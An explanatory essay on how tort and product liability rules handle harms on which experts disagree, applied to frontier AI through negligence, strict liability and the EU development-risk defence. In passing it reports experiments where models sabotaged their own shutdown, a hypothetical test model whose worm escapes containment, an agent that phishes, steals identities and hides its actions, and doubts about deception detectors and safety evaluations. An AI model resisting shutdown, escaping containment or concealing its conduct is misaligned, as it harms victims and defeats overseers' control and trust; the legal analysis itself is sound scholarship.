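# Liability rules for harms that experts have not yet reached consensus on

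## How a liability claim works and where expert opinion enters it

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone else has harmed them, and its liability rules determine when the defendant has to pay. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges developed most of these rules case by case, and legislatures change them by statute. The European Union also has rules on defective products, which its member states write into national law. Damages compensate the injured person, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to be careful.

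In most injury lawsuits, the science is not in dispute. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, the court doesn't need an expert to establish that the collision could break the cyclist's leg. Lawsuits over asbestos, silicone breast implants and the weedkiller glyphosate were harder because, at some stage in each dispute, experts disagreed about what the product did to people. The problem is greater for highly capable AI systems, because some of the harms that researchers warn of have never happened.

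A claimant in a civil case ordinarily has to show that their account is more likely true than not. They do not have to show expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among qualified specialists. A jury (in England, usually a judge sitting alone) can accept the claimant's account even when two well-qualified experts have contradicted each other. American judges first screen what the experts may tell a jury.

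### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damages (the claimant's loss). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that these elements vary little between American states.

A hypothetical case from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, illustrates how a liability claim works. Researchers at a company testing a powerful general-purpose AI model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm finds a hole in the company's containment, escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. Suppose a hospital loses its computers and sues.

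The hospital can easily show that it was owed a duty. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the hospital does not have to be a customer. The duty is narrower for emotional or reputational injury.

The argument would start with breach. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, lists the usual considerations: the foreseeable risks, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome adequate safeguards would be. Courts also look at precedent, expert scientific opinion and industry practice. Breaking a safety statute, or ignoring a safety standard that other firms follow, counts heavily against a defendant. The hospital's expert might testify that a competent laboratory runs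 such tests on machines with no outside connection. The company's expert might answer that its containment was as good as anyone's at the time.

To prove causation, the hospital must show that this worm wrecked its computers and that the precaution it says was missing would have prevented the damage. Causation is unusually easy to prove in the worm's case. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login a criminal steals with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. A court will also usually refuse compensation for an unforeseeable injury, and the authors call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". The loss is easy to price when computers are ruined, but not when an election or public debate is damaged, and tort law deals badly with that kind of harm.

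Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The hospital would not have to prove breach, so it would not have to say what the company should have done differently, but it would still have to prove causation and loss. In American law, one basis for strict liability is an abnormally dangerous activity, which stays highly risky even when done carefully and is not in common use. The standard example is storing explosives in a populated area. Building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category.

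Products liability is a set of special rules that make manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict liability and tests that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. That description is more accurate than "strict", as lawyers often call it. The rules apply only to products. In 2024 the few American decisions mostly held that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object, but the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists software as a product.

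### Five questions that courts put to experts

Expert opinion can enter a claim at five points.

| Question | Where it matters | In the worm case |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous was the activity? | Whether strict liability applies | Does testing a model on malware stay risky even with good containment? |
| What could have been known? | Foreseeability; a product maker's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect | Had specialists warned that a test like this could escape? |
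| What care was reasonable? | Breach | Did competent laboratories keep such tests off the network? |
| What caused the harm? | Causation, under all three regimes | Did this worm, and not some other fault, wreck the computers? |
| How large was the risk? | Breach; some proposals for damages above the claimant's loss | How likely was a far worse outbreak? |

Different parts of a claim call for different experts. Engineers who know what other firms do may be more useful than the most distinguished scientist in the field for judging whether a defendant took reasonable care. A warning can be important evidence of what could have been known, even if many specialists reject it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that warnings from many AI experts about serious misuse, together with the companies' own acknowledgements, will tend to make such misuse foreseeable in law. The experts need not agree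 on how likely the misuse is.

Moving from negligence to strict liability therefore changes which expert disputes a court has to resolve, but some remain. The hospital would no longer need to argue about network connections, but if it relied on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, it would have to argue about how dangerous the activity was.

### Whether the harm is possible

Experts can disagree about at least three questions of AI risk: whether a harm can happen at all, how probable it is, and whether some precaution would prevent it. A court could need an answer to any of these, and evidence on one is often poor evidence on another.

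The argument over whether AI could cause human extinction reached the general press in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said a system much smarter than today's could trick a laboratory worker into building and releasing a deadly virus.

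Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable and that these predictions are not. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, disputed the virus scenario itself. He argued that making a working pathogen depends on sequence, temperature, order and environment, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Xing's objection seems to be that the path is very hard, which is a point about how probable the harm is. Khlaaf's is more fundamental, because if no evidence could count against the prediction, it is unclear what an expert witness would be testifying to.

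Extinction will never be the subject of a lawsuit, so the dispute over it matters to liability through smaller harms along the same path, such as an outbreak that kills some hundreds of people after an AI system helped with the laboratory work. An expert can think extinction by virus absurd and still think such an outbreak foreseeable. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio whose second edition came out in 2026, is relevant mainly for its range. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a catalogue of threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Listing a harm in such a catalogue helps to show that a developer could have known of it, but doesn't establish how likely the harm was.

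### How probable it is

The longest-running source of numerical estimates is a series of surveys that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution for the 1,321 people who answered that wording. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

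AI Impacts collected a newer round of survey responses in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reported that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, including 26% who put it at 25% or more, and the rest put it below 10%. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and 1,580 of them entered the analysis. The survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its names.

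Saeri and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement that came only from misunderstanding by using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, with each expert rating only risks within their own field. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, within the following five years. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

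These are averages across the panel, and a few very high answers can pull an average up. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most about the worst outcomes. According to the study, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, since one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The difference in definition explains part of the gap, but it is hard to tell how much.

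A lawyer or an expert witness who asked a chatbot for the state of expert opinion could wrongly conclude that researchers agree. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because the models probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys.

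The spread in expert estimates would probably matter less in court than its size suggests when the possible harm is grave enough. If a million lives could be lost, a cheap precaution looks reasonable whether the probability is 5% or 10%, while at 0.01% the answer depends more on what the precaution costs. A more awkward problem is that the AI Impacts question covers the whole future of AI, while a court has to judge one company's conduct with one system. An expert who answers "10%" to the survey may think that this system posed no such danger.

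### Whether a precaution works

The same Delphi panel also considered a world in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. These estimates suggest that precautions help, but they are of almost no use to a claimant who has to name the precaution that the defendant should have taken. Saeri and colleagues kept the description deliberately short, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and the survey did not ask which measures would work. A newer survey has the same limitation. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but researchers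 who want more caution can still disagree completely about which safeguard to install.

The most important precaution for frontier models is often a test, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about what the tests measure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed experiments on misalignment, in which AI systems act against what their developers or users want. One team had reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down even when instructed to allow it, and had interpreted this as self-preservation. Two other researchers then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. The two explanations call for different remedies, because clearer instructions might fix confusion but would do much less about a model that was trying to stay switched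 on.

Some studies train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, then use a second AI model to judge how often it misbehaves on unrelated questions. When Gupta and colleagues scored one fixed set of answers under different judging rules, the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were still classed as misaligned. They tested two detectors designed to find deception inside a model, and both often flagged harmless material such as sarcasm or an actor's lines.

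They conclude that researchers should match the claim to the evidence, and they distinguish between showing that a model does something, showing that the behaviour has harmful effects, and showing why the model does it. These distinctions also apply fairly well to a lawsuit. An experiment that only records a behaviour may be enough to put a developer on notice, and so bear on what could have been known. To prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented the injury, a claimant would normally want some evidence of why the behaviour occurs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that many experiments on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, take place in unrealistic settings and show what a model can do when prompted, not what it tends to do.

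Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their demand for more rigour. Industries used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent, and a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues answer that weak evidence can already justify monitoring, documentation and outside evaluation, as long as nobody describes it as settled.

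Doubts about the tests also hurt defendants. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI system is aligned. Developers have to infer it from indirect tests whose errors may be correlated, so a long list of passed tests can give false reassurance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes treating every safety result as provisional until other teams have tried hard to refute it. If a company's expert testifies that the model passed its evaluations, the claimant's lawyer will probably use both papers to challenge that testimony.

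### Frazier, Weil and the case for waiting

Frazier and Weil took opposite sides in June 2025 on whether this much disagreement counts for or against using liability at all. State legislatures then had more than 1,000 AI bills before them, and the House of Representatives had just voted for a ten-year moratorium on many kinds of state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium in July.

Frazier began with Megan Garcia's wrongful-death suit against Character.AI and Google, which a federal judge had allowed to proceed. Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. Frazier thought such suits were warranted, but he worried that judges without deep technical expertise would make decisions that shape the whole industry while, in his words, "societal norms around AI are still forming". State bills used phrases like "reasonable protections"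 and "unreasonable risk", and nobody had agreed on what those phrases required, who should set the standard, or which company in the chain from developer to user should meet it. He also feared weak enforcement, a shortage of qualified auditors and compliance costs that small firms could not afford, and he wanted Congress to set uniform rules. Most of these last concerns would remain even if every expert agreed about AI risk.

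Weil accepted that norms were unsettled but drew the opposite conclusion. Safety rules written in advance impose costs at once, so legislators first have to agree on how large the risk is and how much to spend on it. An approval system, like the one for new drugs, depends on officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Under liability, a developer pays for an injury only after it happens. A developer who is right that its system is harmless therefore pays nothing, and those who think the system is dangerous do not have to convince others beforehand.

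That reasoning is mostly an argument for strict liability, as Weil more or less says. He expects courts applying negligence to examine too little of a defendant's conduct. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He thinks they would likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

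Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, reflects the liability rule he prefers. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. Under existing law, Weil says, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. The bill would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Frazier objected that this could make even a careful developer liable, which is what Weil intends. Liability would still depend partly on what users and intermediaries could have foreseen, and experts could disagree about that.

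Liability may move the need for a risk estimate rather than remove it. A company that puts the chance of disaster near zero will spend little to prevent one, however strict the rule. Weil (2024) conceded in an earlier essay, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that any programme for reducing AI risk rests at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is. To counter over-confident developers, he proposed compulsory insurance, which would bring in an underwriter with money at stake. Someone also has to decide that AI developers should bear strict liability, and a legislature that thinks the technology is safe has little reason to impose it.

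Weil also warned that a moratorium would leave nobody liable for AI harms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* disputes this, arguing that negligence and products liability would still apply to AI under a moratorium on AI-specific state rules. If so, the practical choice may be between special liability rules for AI and the general law of negligence. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the worm example, has published a qualified defence of applying negligence law to these models.

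The hardest point between the two sides is hindsight. Fathom, an AI policy group, sympathises with a juror who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that was then young and confused. By the time of the verdict, it adds, companies may learn nothing from the answer about what reasonable care has become. Weil thinks jurors will know more than a regulator could have known in advance, because they will have seen how a particular system failed, which is evidence of how dangerous it was. Both may be right, because they are addressing different questions. A jury may learn a great deal about the size of the risk from a failure in 2030, but in a negligence case it must also decide what a careful developer could have known in 2026, and the failure is a poor guide to that.

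## What a maker is taken to have known

A product can injure people years before scientists agree that it is dangerous. If courts considered only what a manufacturer actually knew, a company that read no scientific research would face less risk of liability than one that employed toxicologists. Courts and legislatures therefore hold makers to a wider body of knowledge than the company's own, but they disagree about how wide it should be.

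There are roughly four rules for deciding what a maker is taken to have known. Under a general-acceptance rule, a maker is responsible for the risks that the relevant scientific community broadly recognises. Under a best-science rule, the most advanced research of the day counts, even if most specialists have not caught up with it. Under an any-expert rule, one qualified person's warning is enough, provided that the maker could have found it. Under a hindsight rule, the court assumes that the maker knew everything known by the time of the trial. Only the general-acceptance rule requires anything like expert consensus, and even that rule does not involve counting how many experts agree.

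### Asbestos and the American rules

The date by which people knew asbestos was dangerous depends on the disease and the workers in question. Manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral, into insulation for much of the twentieth century. In 1930 British government investigators reported that its dust scarred the lungs of textile workers. A British study linked asbestos work to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 South African researchers linked the mineral to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A large American study of insulation installers followed in 1964.

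In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies answered that when they sold the insulation, nobody could have known that it endangered the people installing it. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow that defence. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct, so it would treat the manufacturers as if they had known of the danger. On policy grounds, it added that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability for unknown dangers gives them a motive to do safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what science could have discovered decades earlier.

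The argument about research has some merit, even though no company can warn of a danger that it has no means of discovering. A company does not know in advance which dangers are undiscoverable, so a hindsight rule still gives it some reason to look.

The New Jersey court retreated from *Beshada* within two years. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. The court held that a drug maker has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about, and it confined *Beshada* to its own facts. But the manufacturer has to prove that the information was not available when it sold the drug. This burden helps claimants, and it can decide a case about events long ago, when the records are thin and neither side can prove much.

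California settled on a general-acceptance rule. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court let a manufacturer defend itself with evidence of what scientists knew when it sold the product. *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996) applied the same approach to prescription drugs. A claimant alleging a failure to warn must show that the risk was known or knowable under the generally accepted science of the time. The claimant can argue that a risk was knowable if accepted methods would have revealed it but nobody had run the test, though a new and disputed finding is much harder to use.

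American lawyers call evidence of this kind "state of the art", and they use the phrase loosely. Arbour (2014) points out in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence* that the American Law Institute's summary of products liability law records three meanings: what the industry customarily does, the safest technology in commercial use, and the most advanced scientific knowledge. A company that follows industry custom can still be years behind the research.

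### The European development-risk defence

The European law on defective products also followed a disaster, the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women caused severe birth defects. Discussions started around 1970, and the resulting 1985 Directive makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. Its development-risk defence excuses a producer when the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

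The usual justification for the defence is that liability for undiscoverable dangers would discourage innovation, raise insurance premiums and keep some products off the market. Governments disagreed so sharply about this that the Directive let each member state leave the defence out. Arbour's survey found that Finland and Luxembourg had left it out entirely. Others excluded the products that had caused scandals at home, so German makers of medicines and French suppliers of blood products cannot use the defence.

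A claimant under the 1985 Directive must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect. To escape liability under Article 7(e), the producer must then prove that nobody could have found the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product went on the market. How hard it is to prove this negative depends on how much of the world's knowledge the producer has to account for.

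The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997) is the main authority on that question. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 had reworded the defence so that a producer escapes liability if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission objected that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could win by showing that it had taken the industry's standard precautions.

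The court interpreted the Directive strictly. The law presumes that a producer knew the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", regardless of what it actually knew. An industry's practices and safety standards do not determine what was discoverable. As the only concession to producers, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

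Britain nevertheless won. The Act put the burden of proof on the producer, set no limit on the knowledge that counted, and required British judges to interpret it in line with the Directive. The Commission could not cite any British judgment that had interpreted it otherwise. The European Court of Justice left national courts to decide what "accessible" means and did not explain how to identify the most advanced knowledge when advanced researchers disagree.

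### When one scientist disagrees

Giuseppe Tesauro addressed that problem before the judges ruled, as the case's Advocate General, a senior adviser who gives the court a non-binding opinion. He observed that science does not advance in a straight line, and that scientists may dismiss a colleague's discovery as unreliable, then accept it almost unanimously years later. He concluded that the state of knowledge is not the same as majority opinion. In his view, once there is a single isolated opinion that the product may be defective or hazardous, the manufacturer is "no longer faced with an unforeseeable risk" and loses the defence.

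Tesauro softened this by asking whether the knowledge was reasonably accessible. His example was a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in a local Chinese-language journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find that paper, so it would keep its defence. It would have much more trouble explaining why it had missed an American study in an international English-language journal. The relevant knowledge is "all data in the information circuit of the scientific community as a whole", taking into account how likely each piece realistically was to circulate.

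In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English judge Mr Justice Burton took these passages to be the law, although the European court had never expressly approved them. *Product Liability II*, from legalguide.ie, reproduces much of his judgment. He found the Manchurian example unhelpful, because a region might be famous for the product in dispute. His preferred example of inaccessible knowledge was something like unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory. It has held up better than the Manchurian one. Arbour suggests that online databases and the dominance of English in science may have made accessibility a minor issue, and machine translation has presumably reduced it further.

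If nearly everything published is accessible, the isolated-opinion rule becomes very demanding. The legal scholar Christopher Newdick imagined a lucky claimant who finds relevant research from a field that no one in the industry had any reason to follow. Under a literal reading of the Directive, that research would defeat the defence.

Tesauro also seems to conflate isolated opinions with advanced research. He equated the state of knowledge with the most advanced research carried out at the time, but an opinion may be isolated because the research behind it is poor. Arbour's example is a 2012 study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues, who reported that rats developed tumours and organ damage after consuming genetically modified maize or a glyphosate herbicide. Other scientists objected that this strain of rat tends to develop tumours anyway and that the statistics were inconclusive. The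 journal withdrew the paper in November 2013, and its editors described the results as inconclusive, not incorrect. For about a year, then, the study was an isolated opinion that was peer-reviewed and easily accessible. It would have counted as part of the state of knowledge under an any-expert rule, but a court applying a best-science rule would first have had to decide whether the research was any good.

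A false alarm cannot by itself make anyone liable under the any-expert rule, so the rule is less harsh than it sounds. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A maker that ignores a lone scientist loses its defence only if the danger turns out to be real. But the maker has to decide what to do before it knows which lone scientists are right, and testing every alarm may be expensive.

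Not every court has gone as far as Tesauro. Australia copied the European defence, and its courts applied it to Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the company withdrew in 2004 after a study found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and similar events. An earlier study, VIGOR, had become available in March 2000. The appeal court held that this one study was not enough to establish scientific knowledge of the danger, so Merck could use the defence. Under Tesauro's rule, VIGOR would probably have defeated the defence. According to an Australian textbook that Arbour quotes, the defence can apparently cover a drug sold after someone has noticed a possible risk but before anyone has established that it is real. The statutory words are nearly the same, but Tesauro read them as an any-expert rule, while the Australian court required something close to general acceptance.

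### Dangers that everyone knew about and nobody could detect

In the blood case, the 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and they put the share in Britain at 1% to 3%. For part of the period no test could identify the infected bags, and Britain did not begin screening until September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the defence should protect them because they had known of the danger in general but could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag.

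Burton rejected the argument. He held that the relevant knowledge is generic, so once accessible information shows that some of the products have the defect, a producer who keeps supplying them does so at its own risk. This applied even though the blood service had a duty to supply hospitals and could not simply stop. He reasoned that the defence protects producers against unknown risks, and this risk was known. An occasional faulty item can still qualify for the defence, but only until the problem becomes known.

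Other European courts had reached different answers to the same problem. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for a person injured by an exploding mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack, although the bottler had put its bottles through seven inspections using the latest technology. In 1999 an Amsterdam court allowed the defence in the case of a patient given blood from a donor who had caught HIV too recently for any test to show it. The risk was known, since the blood supplier had itself put the chance at one in a million, and the decision is hard to reconcile with Burton's.

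Burton also recognised, in producers' favour, that a danger the public fully knows about and accepts may not be a defect, because nobody has a right to expect a knife that cannot cut. This did not help the authorities with hepatitis C, because doctors knew of the infection but rarely told patients. Burton held that knowledge confined to the medical profession was irrelevant to what the public could expect. In deciding whether there was a defect, he also refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infection, since that would reintroduce negligence.

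Expert knowledge and public knowledge can have opposite effects on a claim. An accessible expert warning takes away the maker's development-risk defence. But if the same warning becomes common knowledge and people keep buying the product knowing the risk, the maker may be able to argue that the product was never defective.

### What Directive 2024/2853 changes

A new Directive, 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 one, but only for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The Directive does not apply in England, where the 1987 Act remains in force.

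Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or over the internet. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. The development-risk defence moves to Article 11. It still depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a producer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

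Under the 1985 Directive, a court considers what science could reveal on the day the product went into circulation, so a paper published a month later does not count. The new Directive extends this period for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still supply software updates. This changes little for a car part, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and updates it every few weeks must keep following the research for as long as it does so. The position of a developer that releases a model for anyone to download is less clear. It cannot recall the copies, but it may be able to publish a corrected version, and lawyers will probably argue about whether that amounts to control.

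Member states can keep their existing exceptions to the development-risk defence. They can introduce new ones only for particular categories of product, and only if the exception serves a public interest and is proportionate. A government could in principle deny the defence to makers of some class of AI system. The Directive also adds presumptions that help claimants prove their case and requires defendants to disclose evidence, but these changes affect proof more than the knowledge rule itself.

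Some critics of the defence worry more about its effect on research than about compensation. Arbour notes that knowing too much may be against a producer's interest, because its own findings can destroy its defence. A drug company that suspects a side effect in one group of patients may prefer not to run a trial to check. Failing to test may amount to negligence, but the claimant would have to prove it. A study for the European Commission also concluded that the defence could fail to give producers the right incentives to advance safety knowledge in some important situations. An any-expert rule reduces the problem when outsiders can do the research, but helps much less when only the maker has the data.

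### One warning under four rules

Suppose that in 2027 a university toxicologist publishes a study in an English-language journal, warning that a new coating for frying pans damages the liver. Most specialists doubt it. In 2028 a company sells a pan with that coating, and in 2030 the buyer develops liver disease. In 2040, after much more research, specialists agree that the toxicologist was right. For the table, suppose also that the buyer can prove the other parts of the claim.

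| Rule | Whose view counts | Is the company liable for the pan it sold in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | The relevant scientific community, broadly agreed | Probably not: in 2028 most specialists doubted the danger |
| Best available science | The most advanced researchers, even if they are a minority | Depends on whether the 2027 study was the best evidence then available |
| Any accessible expert opinion | One qualified expert whose work the company could have found | Yes: the study was in circulation before the sale |
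| Hindsight | Scientists at the time of the trial | Yes, if the trial comes after 2040, even if nobody had written the 2027 study |

If the toxicologist publishes two years later, in 2029, the company keeps its defence under an any-expert rule, because the pan has already left the company's control. If the product were software that it was still updating in 2029, the company would lose the defence under the 2024 Directive but keep it under the 1985 one.

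The best-science rule is probably the hardest of the four to apply, because a judge must rank studies that specialists themselves rank differently. Under the general-acceptance rule, the judge needs only a rough idea of what most specialists thought, and the any-expert rule requires little more than a library search. But the best-science rule is the only one that gives more weight to good research than to bad. The general-acceptance rule gives very little weight to a careful minority study, and the any-expert rule gives a careless study as much weight as any other.

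The date of the lawsuit matters too. If the customer sues in 2031, her only evidence that the coating can damage a liver is the same lone study. It may be enough to defeat the company's defence but too weak to prove causation. If she waits for the specialists to agree, she may be too late. Under both Directives, a claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, which here means 2038. The new Directive allows twenty-five years when a personal injury was slow to appear, but it is doubtful that this covers her, because her illness appeared in 2030 and only its explanation took until 2040.

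A French vaccine case, *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, tested the old ten-year limit. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union summary, Advocate General Laila Medina considered the limit incompatible with the right to an effective remedy when courts apply it without regard to people whose progressive disease has not stabilised within ten years. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, thought that a judgment following Medina's opinion would probably cause a major shift in European product liability. Medina's reasoning would help a patient whose disease is still developing, but it would not obviously help one who has been ill for years and is waiting for scientists to agree on the cause.

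### Which AI warnings would count

Accessibility would exclude very few warnings about AI. Researchers publish in English and online, often before peer review, and the large AI companies employ people who read this work. The International AI Safety Report and similar catalogues are free to download. The main exception would be Burton's, a finding that a rival laboratory has not published. Outsiders could not have found a company's own unpublished test results either, but the company had access to them and would struggle to argue in court that they were not part of the state of knowledge.

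An any-expert rule that also counted every prediction would leave AI developers with almost no defence. Someone has predicted that AI systems will deceive their users, help terrorists, drive people to suicide, crash markets, resist shutdown and kill everyone. Nearly any injury would match one of those predictions. Developers would then pay for everything that a hindsight rule covers, though plaintiffs would first have to find a prediction that matched the injury.

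Courts would probably not go that far. European legislators kept the defence in 2024 in the same text that extended the Directive to software, so they presumably expected some software producers to be able to use it. The wording of the defence also supports a narrower reading, because the knowledge has to be enough to reveal the defect, and a prediction of disaster from AI in general doesn't reveal a defect in any particular product.

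The blood case helps show how specific a warning should be. Burton called the necessary knowledge generic, but in 1988 specialists knew that a particular kind of product carried a particular infection, and roughly how often. Thomas Larsen's warning that a system much smarter than today's could trick a laboratory worker into releasing a virus describes only a possible outcome and a kind of system that did not yet exist. A paper showing that models with a certain kind of training give usable laboratory instructions when a user phrases the request in a certain way would be much closer to the hepatitis evidence, and a developer could use it to check its own model.

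Much AI research falls between those two. Arbour discusses the 2009 Air France crash, in which ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The official investigators described the blockage as a phenomenon that the aviation community knew of but misunderstood. Similarly, experiments have recorded models sabotaging their own shutdown, but researchers disagree about the cause. For the development-risk defence, the record of the behaviour is probably enough to count as knowledge despite that disagreement.

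Developers could use a passage in Tesauro's own opinion. He explained the defence as a fair division of risk, in which producers bear the risks they can quantify but not development risks, which are by nature unquantifiable. A company may learn from an isolated warning that a danger exists but not how likely it is, and no insurer could price the danger on that basis. By this reasoning, many of the gravest AI risks look like development risks, however often people have predicted them. But Tesauro also held that one isolated opinion is enough to make a risk foreseeable, and he did not require the expert to quantify it. Although these two parts of his opinion are compatible for a drug with a measurable side effect, they are hard to reconcile for AI risks that have been predicted and cannot be quantified.

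Well-known faults are easier to judge. Every developer knows that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but none can predict which answers will be false. The blood authorities were in a similar position, so under Burton's reasoning the development-risk defence would fail. The developer would do better to argue that users also know about false answers and accept them, so a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes is still as safe as the public is entitled to expect. This argument might work for a general chatbot with clear warnings. It would be much weaker for a medical product advertised as accurate, and in either case a warning cannot waive the producer's liability.

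The defence would then cover only behaviour that nobody had described in enough detail to look for. Before researchers tried it, developers had little reason to suspect that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. If such misbehaviour injured a customer before the first paper came out, the company would have a fair claim to the defence. A company that released a similar model after the paper would not. Under the new Directive, the first company would also lose the defence for later injuries if it was still running the model when the paper appeared.

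## Which activities are dangerous enough for strict liability

The computer worm in the opening example escaped during an internal test, before the company had supplied anything to a customer, so products liability would be little help to the hospital. The hospital could sue for negligence, or it could argue that the test was an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the company strictly liable even without a product or defect. But it would then have to persuade a court that the test was dangerous enough, and experts may disagree about that.

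### The two American tests

The rule grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. American judges now usually start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Each state's courts choose whether to follow them. The Second Restatement justifies the rule on the ground that a business which creates an abnormal danger for its own purposes should compensate the people it hurts, however careful it was.

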